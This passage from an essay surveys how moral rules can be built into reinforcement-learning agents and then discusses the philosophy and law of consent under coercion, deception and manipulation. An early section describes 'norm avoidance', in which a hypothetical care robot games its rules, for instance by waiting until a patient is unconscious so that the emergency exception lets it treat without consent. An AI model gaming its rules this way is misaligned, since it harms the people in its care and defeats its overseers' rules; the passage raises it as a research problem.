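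A limit on the rate of violations breaks independence instead. Bowling and colleagues give an abstract example. For a concrete version, suppose a hospital wants as much health as possible, subject to an expected violation rate of at most 5 percent. It prefers plan A, with a rate of 5 percent, to plan B, which produces more health but has a rate of 8 percent. Now mix each plan half and half with the same plan that has no violations. The rates fall to 2.5 and 4 percent, both within the limit, so the hospital now prefers the mixture containing B because it produces more health.

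### Keeping the rule outside the reward

Some computer scientists respond by keeping norms out of the reward. Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, give the example of a home care robot that should remind someone to take their medication, help them shower, and make breakfast. The quickest order may not be the one the person expects, and on some days they may want to linger over coffee. Makarova and Abbas think it is easy to reward speed, but that a reward which balances all these obligations and permissions is easy to get wrong. They instead state the rules in a formal logic of obligation, and their algorithm looks for the policy that collects the most reward while satisfying the rules. It finds a local optimum, which may not be the best policy overall. A rule can include a probability, such as "with probability at least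 0.99, do not enter the bedroom without permission". The designer still has to decide how much risk is acceptable, but can state that decision in the rule instead of hiding it in the ratio of a reward to a penalty.

Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, has a separate component judge whether the agent has violated a norm. The component weighs arguments from several stakeholders about whether the norm applies in the circumstances. While developing this system, Alcaraz identified a problem called *norm avoidance*, in which an agent games the norms, for instance by creating circumstances in which a norm no longer applies. Hospitals, for example, let doctors treat unconscious patients without consent in an emergency. A robot with that exception in its rules might learn to postpone asking until the patient passes out. Keeping the rule separate from the reward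 doesn't prevent this, since the robot would be complying with the rule as written.

### Turning moral theories into rankings

Philosophers have asked much the same question about *consequentialism*, the view that an act is right if no available alternative has a better outcome. To *consequentialize* a rival theory is to find a ranking of outcomes under which consequentialism counts the same acts as right. *Consequentialize This* (Brown 2011) quotes James Dreier's method, which is to take whatever features of an act the theory considers relevant and "build them into the consequences". If a theory forbids operating without consent, then an unconsented operation counts as a bad consequence. This works only if an outcome includes the act itself and everything before it, which is the philosophers' version of adding a memory variable.

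The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* distinguishes three motives for doing this. Douglas Portmore and others are drawn to the idea that one may always bring about the outcome one has most reason to prefer, and want to keep it without accepting utilitarianism's more objectionable verdicts. Dreier and Jennie Louise think that a theory and its consequentialized version are the same theory in two notations, like a temperature in Celsius and in Fahrenheit, so the division between consequentialists and their opponents isn't substantive. Seth Lazar has the practical motive that once a theory is expressed as a ranking, decision theory can extend it to cases where people don't know all the facts, such as the surgeon with the lost form.

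Some ways of adding consent to a theory of outcomes fail to capture what consent does. *Utilitarianism, Altruism, and Consent* (Meacham 2022) modifies utilitarianism so that people may disregard losses to those who consent to them. In Meacham's example, a parent can work a week of overtime to buy a child a birthday present, which lowers the parent's well-being by 2 units and raises the child's by 1. Ordinary utilitarianism forbids this, but Meacham's view permits it because the parent consents to the loss. This is a plausible account of sacrifice. It doesn't support an objection to removing the patient's growth without consent, because a lack of consent matters on this view only when there is a loss, and the operation left the patient better off.

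### One violation to prevent two

So far a single ranking of whole histories seems to be enough, but it fails when people's duties conflict with the goal of reducing violations overall. Suppose a surgeon, Omar, is about to operate on two patients who have refused. Another surgeon, Lena, can stop him only by taking the last free operating theater and operating there on a patient who hasn't consented. Many people think she must not do this, and would say the same about Omar if the roles were reversed.

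Emet (2010), in *Agent-Relative Restrictions and Agent-Relative Value*, gives a short argument, using killings, that no ranking shared by everyone can deliver both verdicts. Write L1 for the outcome in which Lena violates one patient's consent and L2 for the outcome in which she violates two patients' consent, and O1 and O2 for the same outcomes with Omar. If Lena must not violate one patient's consent to prevent two violations by Omar, O2 has to rank above L1. If Omar must not do it to prevent two by Lena, L2 has to rank above O1. Now add the assumption that fewer violations by the same person are better, other things equal. Then:

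L1 is better than L2, which is better than O1, which is better than O2, which is better than L1.

L1 is therefore better than itself, which is impossible. Giving every violation infinite disvalue avoids the contradiction but has an absurd implication. As Emet points out about killings, a million would then be no worse than one.

The usual solution is an *agent-relative ranking*, which can differ from one agent to another. Lena ranks one violation of her own as worse than two by Omar, and Omar ranks one of his own as worse than two by Lena. Each ranking is consistent, and a contradiction arises only if they are combined. In reinforcement learning, this means giving each agent a penalty only for its own violations. If two surgical robots shared a single score for the whole hospital, a robot could raise that score by committing one violation to prevent two.

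There are other ways to draw the same distinction. *Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View* keeps a single ranking of outcomes but treats "I kill someone" as a different outcome from "Hans kills someone", even when I am Hans. It ranks all the first-person killings at the bottom. Schuessler (2020), in *Why deontologists should reject agent-relative value and embrace agent-relative accountability*, keeps the value of an act the same for everyone and makes accountability agent-relative instead. Everyone has reason to want less lying, but on this view a person who could have stopped other people's lies only by lying is not accountable for those lies.

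Even an agent-relative ranking may not be enough. A surgeon who loses 10 points for each of their own violations would commit one today to avoid committing two next week. Portmore notes in *Consequentializing Agent-Centered Restrictions* that the strictest kind of rule, a *side constraint*, forbids even this. A ranking can reproduce a side constraint only if it is relative to time as well as to the agent, as *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* mentions. For an artificial agent, it is simpler to remove unconsented operations from the available actions at every step.

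Brown doubts that theories with agent-relative rankings deserve the name consequentialism. On Brown's definition, a consequentialist theory tells everyone to maximize one and the same ranking of possible worlds. Brown proves that a theory fits this definition exactly when it meets three conditions:

- It permits the same choices to every agent who faces the same options. The rule that Lena and Omar follow breaks this condition.
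- It always leaves at least one permissible option. A theory breaks this condition if it absolutely forbids driving into people without their consent, even when a driver's brakes have failed and every available path has someone on it.
- If one option is right and another wrong when both are available, the second is never right while the first is available. Suppose a rule permits any treatment at least 80 percent as good as the best one on offer. With treatments worth 80, 100 and 120, the treatment worth 80 is wrong and the one worth 100 is permissible. Take away the one worth 120 and both are permissible.

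This shows that consequentialism has content, since some theories don't fit it. It does not show that Lena's rule is incoherent, and Brown says as much, explaining that such a theory gives each person something different to maximize. We can still write down a utility function for Lena alone.

### Is the ranking only bookkeeping?

The procedure can look circular. One decides which acts are wrong, ranks their outcomes lowest, and then says the acts are wrong because their outcomes rank lowest. It also works in reverse: the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how to "Kantianize" utilitarianism by saying that an act respects humanity if and only if it maximizes pleasure. Almost any theory can take almost any form, so the existence of a consequentialist version of a rule about consent is no evidence that consequences explain the rule.

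Schuessler compares this to astronomy. Until the seventeenth century, Ptolemy's Earth-centered system gave the same observable positions for the stars as its sun-centered rival, but it didn't explain them as well. Similarly, a ranking could get every case of consent right and still give the wrong reason.

Emet thinks agent-relative rankings give the wrong reason for Lena's restraint. They imply that Lena should regard her own violation as worse than two of Omar's, which seems self-centered. If she cared that much about who does wrong, one might expect her to care equally about who does good. But a person who insisted on helping a stranger when someone else could help slightly more would be seeking glory. Emet thinks a plausible defense of Lena's restraint has to appeal to what she owes her patient, not to anything special about her.

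Portmore's theory partly answers this by starting from the value of persons. Under this theory, each agent must not treat anyone as a mere means, which involves using them for some end without their free and fully informed consent when they could reasonably refuse. Inflicting a severe headache on Juan to spare several people mild ones would wrong him in this way. Inflicting it to save several people from being killed would not, because Juan could not reasonably refuse. The ranking is still relative to the agent, but the reason for it is a fact about Juan.

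Lazar's practical motive suggests the more modest reply that a representation doesn't have to explain anything. Mark Colyvan, Damian Cox and Katie Steele, who also consequentialize for practical reasons, accept that a ranking can reproduce a theory's verdicts while obscuring the reasons for them. Similarly, a surgeon's calendar shows Tuesday's operations without explaining why anyone needs them. If the task is to calculate what to do when a form is missing, a utility function that gives the right verdicts is good enough.

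This reply works for cases someone has already judged, but it is weaker for new ones, because someone has to decide how to label them. Two labeling functions might give the same label to every signature a hospital has ever collected, yet give different labels to a new one from a patient whose doctor chose the wording that gets the most agreement. The ranking can't determine which label is right, but an account of why consent changes what is permitted might. A score of −10 also shows only that something went wrong, and omits information that matters afterward, such as whom the surgeon wronged.

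### Respecting consent and promoting it

People can also value consent in two different ways, and a utility function has to represent the right one. Someone who *promotes* consent tries to maximize consented acts or minimize unconsented ones. Someone who *respects* consent does nothing that requires another person's consent without getting it. Robert Nozick, whom Brown discusses, made this distinction about rights in general. Under a "utilitarianism of rights", the goal is to minimize violations by everyone, so Lena should operate. A side constraint instead limits what she herself may do, regardless of the total number of violations.

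Promoting consented operations also differs from respecting consent when nobody violates consent. A surgeon who retires performs no more consented operations, which is a loss for someone promoting them, but retiring violates nobody's consent. If only consented operations count, a surgeon who performs a hundred of them and one operation without consent ranks above a surgeon who performs ten, all with consent. On the side-constraint view, the hundred consented operations do not excuse the one performed without consent.

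The reward machine above is closer to promotion than it looks. It gives +1 for a consented operation and nothing for leaving a patient alone, so the surgeon earns one point less when a patient refuses. But respecting a refusal should not count as a failure. One fix is to also give +1 for leaving the patient alone after a refusal. A surgeon who has already asked can then earn the same reward whichever answer the patient gives, and so has nothing to gain by influencing it.

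## Which kinds of influence make consent invalid?

A surgeon who has something to gain from a patient's consent could threaten the patient, lie to them, or exploit their reluctance to disappoint a doctor. Philosophers call these kinds of influence coercion, deception and manipulation. Almost everyone agrees that coercion and deception can make consent invalid, and many medical ethicists think manipulation can too. They disagree about why, and the reason affects whether weak threats, small lies and gentle pressure also make consent invalid.

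### Threats, offers and baselines

*Manipulation in the Enrollment of Research Participants* (Mandava and Millum, 2013) defines a threat as a proposal to make someone worse off if they refuse, and an offer as a proposal to make them better off if they agree. A robber with a gun makes a threat, and a neighbor who will pay $20 to have a car washed makes an offer. Threats can make consent invalid, but ordinary offers do not. Judging whether someone would be worse off requires a *baseline*, a situation to compare with.

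Suppose a landlord has illegally switched off a tenant's heating every January, and this year proposes to leave it on if she lets him store furniture in her spare room. His proposal is an offer when compared with the normal course of events (a *predictive* baseline), because refusing leaves her no colder than usual. But it is a threat when compared with how things ought to be (a *normative* baseline), because she is entitled to heating. The predictive baseline can also wrongly count an offer as a threat. *Coercion* (2026), an ethics handout, gives the example of a merchant who raises prices. Customers are worse off than they expected to be, but the merchant has only made them a poorer offer.

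According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, Alan Wertheimer thinks several baselines are useful and that the choice between them depends on the question. If the question is whether the tenant's consent is valid, the normative baseline gives the better answer, but using it to judge whether a proposal is coercive requires first knowing what the two people owe each other.

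### What a threat does to consent

Dougherty (2019), in *Why does duress undermine consent?*, argues that threats do not invalidate consent by overpowering the will. He compares two versions of a story about a struggling nightclub. In one, a customer tells the owner, "Let me into the VIP area or I'll stop coming", which would cost the club $1,000 in profit. In the other, the customer threatens to spread false rumors that would cost the club the same amount. The owner gives in both times, under equal pressure, but only the consent given to avoid the rumors is invalid, because customers may take their business elsewhere but may not slander people.

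The coercer's motives don't explain the difference either. Dougherty imagines someone who knows they will lose control and smash your glasses unless you let them pinch you, and who warns you out of kindness. Your consent to the pinch is still invalid. The penalty also doesn't have to violate the consenter's own rights. If a terrorist threatens to bomb a distant city unless a farmer agrees to be pinched, the farmer's consent is invalid even though the bombing would not violate the farmer's rights.

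Dougherty's explanation is the *Complaint Principle*. Consent is invalid, unless a special exception applies, if:

- the person consents only because someone is imposing a penalty on refusal;
- the person has a legitimate complaint against someone attaching that penalty to refusal; and
- the complaint is about how the penalty changes the person's incentives.

The third condition excludes irrelevant complaints. If the customer who threatens a boycott is the club owner's spouse, the threat might humiliate the owner, who could complain about the humiliation. But the spouse is still free to stay away, so the owner's consent is valid.

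The exception covers threats from third parties. Suppose a bully will smash a woman's vase unless a bystander smashes her teapot. The bystander cannot stop the bully, and the woman, who prefers the vase, asks the bystander to smash the teapot. All three conditions hold, yet the bystander does not seem to wrong her by doing as she asks. Dougherty therefore adds the *Authorization Principle*: a person's consent is valid if they sincerely authorize someone else to act on their behalf in circumstances the other person cannot control. The woman's request is sincere because, given her options, she wants the teapot smashed.

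Now suppose the bully will smash her glasses unless she asks a stranger to pinch her. Asking saves the glasses whether or not the stranger pinches her. She doesn't want the pinch, so her request is insincere and her consent is invalid. The exception also never helps the coercer, because a victim who could direct the coercer's behavior would have them drop the threat.

Under these principles, the woman who agrees to surgery because she is afraid of her husband may give valid consent. Suppose he will hurt her unless the operation takes place, and the surgeon can do nothing about him. She may then sincerely want the surgeon to operate, in which case the Authorization Principle makes her consent valid. If the surgeon could get her to safety, the exception would not apply. The usual verdict in medical ethics, that her consent is invalid, fits better with Millum (2013), who argues in *Consent Under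 Pressure* that an illegitimate and controlling threat from a third party invalidates consent just as a threat from the recipient does.

Other philosophers look more closely at what the recipient owes. Gerver (2021), in *Consent and Third-Party Coercion*, holds that the woman's consent is valid if her options include everything the surgeon has a duty to offer her, and no autonomy-reducing option that the surgeon has a duty not to offer. Enoch (2024), in *Contrastive Consent and Third-Party Coercion*, describes a man who hires a bodyguard because someone has threatened him. The bodyguard may surely keep the fee, even though the man would not have paid it without the threat. Enoch argues that people consent to one thing rather than another, and that the relevant contrast depends on what each party was already entitled to; the man was not entitled to free protection. Bajaj and Tomlin (2023),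 in *Consenting Under Coercion*, take the middle position that consent under third-party coercion is partially valid.

### Bluffs and weak threats

Dougherty (2020), in *Coerced Consent with an Unknown Future*, argues that a robber's threat can invalidate consent even if the gun is empty, because whether people act freely depends on what they believe about their situation. Under the *Subjective Principle*, consent is invalid if a person gives it because they believe that refusing would, or might, bring an illegitimate penalty. The penalty they have in mind must actually be illegitimate. For example, a coach is entitled to cut a player who refuses a steroid test, so a player who takes the test to stay on the team validly consents, even if the player thinks the rule is unjust.

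The principle is hard on people who ask in good faith. If a patient agrees to an operation because they wrongly fear that the surgeon will punish a refusal, their consent is invalid even if the surgeon did nothing to cause that fear and doesn't know about it. Dougherty accepts this consequence, arguing that the patient's rights exist to give the patient control.

Mandava and Millum disagree with Dougherty about how strong a threat must be to invalidate consent. For Mandava and Millum, a threat invalidates consent only when it leaves no reasonable alternative, so a threat to splash someone's shoes is too weak. Their standard is roughly the point at which we stop blaming people for what they do under duress. Dougherty sees no reason to apply that standard to consent. We expect people to withstand some pressure before they do wrong, but someone who gives in to a threat by consenting has done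 nothing that needs an excuse. Dougherty's view seems right when the person who made the threat is also the one who wants the permission, because a minimum strength would let people gain permissions through small threats.

### Deception about deal-breakers

In Florida, Ana Margarita Martinez married Juan Pablo Roque, believing he was a fellow Cuban dissident. He disappeared, and a few days later he revealed on television in Havana that he had been a spy. Dougherty recounts in *Deception and Consent* how Martinez sued the Cuban government, arguing in part that she had not validly consented to sex with Roque. Cuba did not contest the suit, and she won millions of dollars in damages.

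Many people would sympathize with Martinez but would not think that a lie about one's job or natural hair color makes sex nonconsensual. Dougherty (2013), in *Sex, Lies, and Consent*, argues that it can. A *deal-breaker* is a feature of an encounter that makes someone unwilling, all things considered, to go ahead with it. The main argument is short:

1. It is seriously wrong to have sex with someone without their valid consent.
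2. Someone who deceives another person into sex by hiding a deal-breaker does not have that person's valid consent.
3. Therefore, deceiving someone into sex in this way is seriously wrong.

The second premise is the controversial one, and Dougherty defends it in three ways. The first is that people who excuse small lies need to distinguish the core features of sex, such as who the other person is, from peripheral ones, such as that person's job. Dougherty thinks each person should decide for themselves which features are core. In his example, Victoria wants to sleep only with someone who shares her love of peace and animals. Chloe, who has served in the military and likes animals "only to eat or to hunt", pretends to be an animal-loving humanitarian. Anyone who calls these facts peripheral is telling Victoria what she ought to care about in sex.

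The second defense is an analogy. Aisha wants to bring her dog into the apartment of someone who loathes Chihuahuas, so she says that her Chihuahua is a Great Dane. If the owner had said "any dog but a Chihuahua", Aisha would clearly have no permission. Dougherty argues that the same is true if the owner never says this but Aisha knows that the owner objects to Chihuahuas, or only suspects it and lies to be safe. In each case, she uses the lie to get around the owner's objection.

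In his third defense, Dougherty explains why deception has this effect. We waive only the rights we intend to waive, and our intentions have limits that we never think about. Someone who wants to buy a puppy does not intend to buy a rabid one, even if they never think about rabies. Similarly, Victoria did not intend to permit sex with a soldier who likes to hunt, so her consent did not cover what happened.

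This explanation applies even if nobody lies. Suppose Courtney lets Candace store some antique skis in her basement, and neither knows that the skis once belonged to Stalin. Courtney would have refused if she had known. Dougherty concludes that Courtney's consent is invalid, though Candace is blameless. The argument also extends well beyond sex, which troubles Jubb (2017), in *Consent and deception*, because so much of social life is smoothed by deception. By this argument, a dinner guest who is invited back only because they falsely praised the cooking would be trespassing at the second dinner.

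### Manson's criticism

Manson (2017), in *How Not to Think about the Ethics of Deceiving into Sex*, objects that deal-breakers vary in strength. Suppose a woman who avoids older men agrees to sex with one who has dyed his hair, because she finds him witty and attractive. If she had known his age, she would have said no, but only just. Now suppose a devout woman would rather die than sleep with someone outside her religion, but does so because the man lied about his. Manson measures the strength of a deal-breaker by how different things would have to be for the person to know the truth and still agree. On the theory Manson defends, deception makes consent less voluntary by degrees, and only deception about a strong deal-breaker makes it invalid.

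Manson also argues against the idea that consent covers only what we would accept if we knew everything relevant. People often validly consent to things they later regret. For example, a woman has a one-night stand with a man she thinks is shallow, then discovers he is someone she would have wanted a long courtship with. She would have waited had she known, but he has not wronged her.

In another of Manson's examples, a professor named Bob wanders the streets at night in shabby clothes. A neighbor who thinks he is homeless leaves out a package of winter clothes with Bob's name on it. Bob is puzzled but takes them, which seems permissible. If the neighbor had instead put up a sign offering free clothes to the homeless, Bob would have had no right to them. The sign would give permission only to homeless people, whereas the package gives it to Bob in particular, though on a false assumption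 about him. Manson thinks sexual consent is normally like the package.

These examples are strong evidence that a false assumption does not by itself invalidate consent. They are weaker evidence that consent obtained by lying is valid, because neither Bob nor the man at the party deceived anyone. If Bob had pretended to be homeless to get the clothes, it would be much less plausible that he had the neighbor's permission.

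### Disclosure and understanding

Bromwich and Millum (2018), in *Lies, Control, and Consent*, agree with Dougherty that small lies can invalidate consent but reject the explanation that any unknown deal-breaker invalidates it. If it did, people would have to search for deal-breakers, just as a doctor has to check whether a patient with a head injury is competent. Two near strangers after a good first date can be fairly sure that some fact about one of them, such as a vote, a television habit or an old insult, would put the other off. They would have to spend at least an hour going through the possibilities before sleeping together.

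Bromwich and Millum think Dougherty has confused two requirements. The *understanding requirement* concerns what the person consenting must grasp, and the *disclosure requirement* concerns what the person asking must tell them. In their view, deception invalidates consent by violating the disclosure requirement. Someone who lies about a fact they have reason to think will decide the matter takes illegitimate control of the decision. Suppose Yadira wants $50 from Dashawn. She could threaten to post intimate pictures of him online, or pretend to be collecting for child refugees. Either way, she would control what he does with his money. Candace, by contrast, knew no more about the skis than Courtney did, so she did not control Courtney's decision, and Courtney's consent was valid.

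One reply to Manson is that it doesn't matter how easily the victim might have felt differently. Someone who learns that their lover lied about being married won't feel better on hearing that they wouldn't have minded if their life had gone slightly differently. For the consent to be invalid, the lie only had to change the decision this person actually made. It is more reasonable to expect people to resist some threats than others, but they can't resist a lie they don't know about.

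Two lies show where the three accounts differ. In the first, Riya pretends to like Owen's favorite band because not liking it would be a deal-breaker for him. In the second, Riya makes it clear that she will not sleep with a married man and asks Owen whether he is single, and he lies. The table includes the skis case for comparison.

| Account | Lie about the band | Lie about being married | Innocent mistake about the skis |
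|---|---|---|---|
| Dougherty | Invalid | Invalid | Invalid, but nobody is to blame |
| Manson | Valid if the band only tipped the balance | Invalid if marriage was a strong deal-breaker | Valid, like the gift to Bob |
| Bromwich and Millum | Invalid if Riya had reason to think it would decide the matter | Invalid | Valid |

Manson's verdict on the band depends on how much Owen cares about it, and Bromwich and Millum's depends on what Riya had reason to believe. Bromwich and Millum's account explains more of the cases than either rival, but it relies heavily on the word "illegitimate". Dougherty notes that people who bargain may mislead each other about how much they want something or the lowest price they would accept. A car seller who falsely says "I can't go below $5,000" hides a fact that would have changed the buyer's decision, yet the sale seems valid. To explain why, Bromwich and Millum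 would need to explain separately which lies people have a right not to hear.

Tilton and Jenkins Ichikawa (2021) argue in *Not What I Agreed To* that a deceived person's consent can be valid but apply to a different act from the one that took place. Someone who agreed to sex with a condom has not agreed to sex after the other person secretly removes it, whereas a white lie doesn't change the act. Conventions about what words mean help settle which act a person agreed to. Courts have drawn a similar distinction between lies about an act and lies about the reasons for it, though that distinction has its own difficulties.

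### What is manipulation?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised by Robert Noggle in 2026) describes a case in which Irving wants Tonya to do something she doesn't plan to do. If he fails to persuade her with good reasons, he could exaggerate the benefits, make her feel guilty, nag her, threaten to sulk, or make her doubt her own judgment. People would call most of these tactics manipulation, but it is hard to say what they have in common. Most definitions of manipulation belong to one of three families.

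One family of accounts defines manipulation as influence that bypasses reason. Subliminal advertising would be a clear case if it worked as well as people imagine. But none of Irving's tactics bypasses Tonya's reasoning that completely. A broader definition that covers every influence that isn't rational would count dressing up for a job interview as manipulation.

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum offer a more promising version, which defines manipulation as *hidden influence*, meaning influence that people are not aware of and could not easily become aware of. This fits the angioplasty videos, whose viewers may well not have noticed that the figure of 99 percent was swaying them. But the definition has trouble with open tactics. A parent whose teenager keeps nagging for a new phone knows what is going on, and people who are being guilt-tripped often do too. Some philosophers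 reply that the manipulator hides an intention, but the parent also knows that the teenager intends to get a phone.

The second family of accounts treats manipulation as trickery. In 1996, Noggle defined it as an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that apply to those states. Iago does this to Othello by giving him false beliefs and baseless jealousy. A guilt trip also counts if it makes someone feel guiltier than they should. But nagging doesn't have to give anyone a false belief or an inappropriate emotion.

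According to the third family, manipulation is pressure that falls short of coercion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King give the example of a doctor who makes clear they will be upset if a patient doesn't take a drug. The patient isn't convinced the drug is a good idea, but agrees to take it to stay on good terms with the doctor. This definition covers nagging and sulking but not the videos, which put no pressure on anyone.

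Defining manipulation as either trickery or pressure doesn't explain why one word covers both. Noggle's more recent answer is that both work by causing mistakes. Trickery causes mistaken beliefs or emotions, and pressure gets people to act against their own better judgment. The claim about pressure is doubtful, because a parent who buys a phone to stop a child's nagging may correctly judge that a quiet house is worth the money. Shlomo Cohen argues that no strict definition is possible and that influences are manipulative to different degrees. We may not need a definition to decide whether consent is valid. We could follow Anne Barnhill's advice and ask which feature of an influence people object to, and whether that feature is really a problem.

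### Nudges and framing

A *nudge*, as Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein use the term, is a subtle, non-coercive influence meant to help people make better choices. A cafeteria manager might put fruit at eye level, or a surgeon might quote an operation's survival rate instead of its death rate.

Some defenders of nudges argue that such influence cannot be manipulative because it is unavoidable. Something has to be at eye level, and a surgeon who gives both figures still has to give one first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies with the case of Jones, who is on his way to a job interview in a subway car so crowded that passengers can't help bumping into each other. He spots a rival for the job and deliberately bumps him out of the door just as it closes. The fact that some bumping was inevitable does not excuse what Jones did.

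The example shows that people can't excuse a deliberate influence by pointing out that an accidental one would have happened anyway. Some deliberate choices of wording are still acceptable, such as when a surgeon chooses the wording that patients understand best. Choosing the wording that gets the most agreement is more suspicious.

Two surgeons might nevertheless say the same sentence for these two different reasons. If both patients heard and understood the same thing, it would be odd for one's consent to be valid and the other's invalid. Dougherty's case of the kindly warning also suggests that validity does not depend on the asker's motives. The bad motive may count against the surgeon without invalidating the patient's consent.

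Treating consent as invalid whenever the person would have refused under a different wording would block many operations that patients might be glad to have. A patient who says yes after one wording and no after the other has no settled answer for the wording to distort, and their refusal would depend on the wording just as much as their agreement. Yet the refusal would still stand, because a refusal has to meet fewer conditions than consent. It is more practical for the surgeon to give both figures and check whether the patient's answer changes.

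### Does manipulation always void consent?

Mandava and Millum begin with a doctor, Khan, who is struggling to recruit patients for a trial of a blood pressure drug. A colleague suggests making patients wait outside the office, then asking them to enroll from behind the desk in a white coat and stethoscope, because people don't like to say no to doctors. Khan would not threaten anyone or lie about the trial.

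They distinguish three kinds of manipulation:

- *Deceptive manipulation* misleads someone about facts relevant to the decision, as when a seller says that a broken bicycle is in perfect condition.
- *Motivational manipulation* gets someone to act on a desire that they would, on reflection, reject as a reason. In their example, a member of the Hare Krishna movement gives a passerby a flower and then asks for a donation, which she makes because she feels bad about walking on.
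- *Circumstantial manipulation* wrongfully puts someone in a situation where agreeing is the most reasonable thing to do. For example, a man invites a friend to an expensive restaurant, having deliberately left his wallet at home.

Mandava and Millum argue that all three disrespect people's autonomy, but only deceptive manipulation invalidates consent. The passerby knew what she was giving and could easily have walked away, so she can't demand her money back the next day. The friend in the restaurant could have paid for his own half and left. Mandava and Millum reach the same conclusion about researchers who exploit peer pressure. In a vaccine trial in the Gambia, some mothers said they had enrolled their children because they saw other mothers joining. If researchers used this finding to design group sessions in which enthusiastic mothers spoke first, they would be manipulating the others,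 but the resulting consent could still be valid.

Valid consent does not make these tactics acceptable. Researchers may use them only if the study is important enough and no less objectionable method would work. Khan's trial probably fails both tests. Research in northern Ghana might pass them. Some villagers may join just because they feel they have to go along with a chief who has approved the study, but researchers could not work there without that approval.

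Mandava and Millum argue that manipulation that isn't deceptive invalidates consent only if it is as controlling as a serious threat, leaving the person no reasonable alternative. Faden and Beauchamp had given no criterion for how much control by others is too much. Mandava and Millum borrow one from coercion, but it may not suit manipulation. Coercion changes a person's options, so it makes sense to measure it by the options that remain, whereas motivational manipulation changes how the person chooses among the same options. Someone could have a reasonable alternative and still be unable to take it, for instance under hypnosis that really worked. A test based only on the available options would miss this kind of influence, however strong it was.

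An influence might also affect consent years before anyone asks for it. *Consent and the formation of preferences* (2026), on the Blog of the APA, considers preferences that are genuine and unobjectionable in content but formed in a way that makes consent based on them less than fully effective. Outside influence alone can't be the problem, because it shapes nearly all preferences. The post suggests that the influence must be strong pressure from a social source, arising from injustice, but leaves open why all of these conditions should be necessary. On Mandava and Millum's test, such consent could easily be valid, since the person acts on desires they accept on reflection and has reasonable alternatives.

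### One influence, several verdicts

On all these accounts, a robber's gun invalidates consent, and so does a surgeon's lie about a risk that the surgeon knows the patient would never accept. None of them treats consent as invalid because someone was given honest reasons, however persuasive.

If a doctor will be upset when a patient refuses a drug, the doctor is manipulating the patient on the pressure account, but not on the hidden-influence account, because the patient can see exactly what is happening. Mandava and Millum would probably count the patient's consent as valid, since refusing remains a reasonable option.

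Dougherty's verdict would depend on how the doctor would respond to a refusal. If the doctor would only be honestly disappointed, the patient may have no legitimate complaint, just as the nightclub owner has none against a boycott. If the doctor would give them worse care, the patient has a complaint, and the consent is invalid even if they could easily have put up with the worse care. On the Subjective Principle, consent is also invalid if the patient fears worse care but the doctor would never give it. The doctor's words, the patient's answer and the signature on the form could be the same in all these cases.

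## Which lies does the law treat as destroying consent?

Judges have to decide whether a deceived person consented, even though philosophers still disagree about deception. *Commonsense Consent* (Sommers, 2020) describes two New York cases with different outcomes. In 1888, a court held that John De Leon had committed kidnapping when he persuaded a young woman to board a steamship to Panama by promising her work as a governess, while intending to put her to work in a brothel. The court reasoned that his deceit canceled her consent. Two years later, another case concerned a young man who had boarded a ship to Mexico after being promised a railroad job at $35 a month in US money. The job actually paid one Mexican dollar. The court called the lie "a shabby trick, but not a crime".

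Both passengers knew they were boarding a ship, and presumably neither would have boarded if they had known the truth. Lawyers usually try to distinguish such cases by asking whether the lie was about the act itself or only about a reason for agreeing to it.

### Lies about the act and lies about the reason

*Fraud in the factum* is deception about what the act is. In an 1897 North Carolina case, a druggist put croton oil, a violent laxative, in a piece of candy as a prank on a customer. The customer had agreed to eat candy, not croton oil, and the druggist was guilty of assault and battery. *Fraud in the inducement* is deception about a reason for agreeing to an act whose nature the person understands. If the druggist had sold ordinary candy by falsely claiming it came from Paris, the customer would still have known they were eating candy. On the traditional view, the first kind of fraud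 means there was no consent, while the second leaves the consent in place, though the deceived person may have another remedy.

Contract law has a similar distinction. An agreement is *void* if it never had any legal effect, and *voidable* if it stands until the deceived party cancels it. Suppose a fan asks a singer for an autograph, and the page she signs is really a deed to her house. Unless she was careless, the deed is void. If a seller falsely tells a couple that a house has no termites and they buy it, the contract is only voidable, because they knew they were buying a house. They may cancel the contract or keep the house.

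The difference between a void sale and one the seller can cancel matters most to people outside the sale. A swindler who buys a painting by lying can generally pass ownership to an innocent buyer if he resells it before the first owner finds out. But if the first sale was void, the swindler never owned the painting and could not pass on ownership.

Voidability is a sensible compromise for houses and paintings because people can return them, but they can't undo surgery or sex. A criminal court also has to decide whether the person consented at the time, since guilt shouldn't depend on whether the victim later chooses to cancel. So if a lie makes a contract voidable, we can't infer from that how the same lie affects consent to surgery or sex.

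### Money, land and medicine

American federal law takes a broad view of lies told to get money. In *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), the Supreme Court considered a painting company that won contracts to restore a bridge and a train station in Philadelphia. Its project manager, Stamatios Kousisis, had promised to buy about $6.4 million of supplies from a disadvantaged business, as the rules required, but that business only passed along other suppliers' invoices for a small fee. The painting was satisfactory, and the company made a gross profit of more than $20 million. Kousisis argued that this could not be fraud because Pennsylvania had received the work it paid for.

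All nine justices voted to uphold the convictions. The majority held that someone who uses a material lie to draw another person into a transaction can be guilty of federal fraud without trying to cause economic loss. It cited older law, under which many courts had let deceived parties cancel contracts without proving they had lost money.

Justice Gorsuch objected that this would cover a babysitter who lies about her criminal record to get hired and then takes excellent care of the children. The majority answered that the lie must be *material*, but did not choose a definition. *Kousisis v. United States and the Reach of Federal Fraud Statutes* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) describes two possible definitions. Under one, a lie is material if a reasonable person would attach importance to it, or if the liar knew or should have known that the other party would. Under the other, it must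 go to the "very essence" of the bargain. If courts adopt the second, they will restore something like the line between act and inducement as part of the materiality test.

Fraud law also does not have to decide whether the deceived party consented, as sexual-offense law must. Prosecutors in *Kousisis* had to show only that the company set out to obtain Pennsylvania's money by material lies, not that the state never consented to pay.

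Trespass cases are less consistent. *The Riddle of Rape-by-Deception and the Myth of Sexual Autonomy* (Rubenfeld, 2013) gives the standard example, in which someone commits trespass by getting into a house on the pretense of reading the meter. But Sommers points to two cases in which appeals courts held that deception did not turn entry into trespass. In one, reporters with hidden cameras posed as patients to enter a clinic, and in the other, reporters used fake résumés to get jobs at a grocery chain. The difference may be partly that a home is more private than a clinic or a shop, but that distinction is hard to derive from a general rule about lies and consent.

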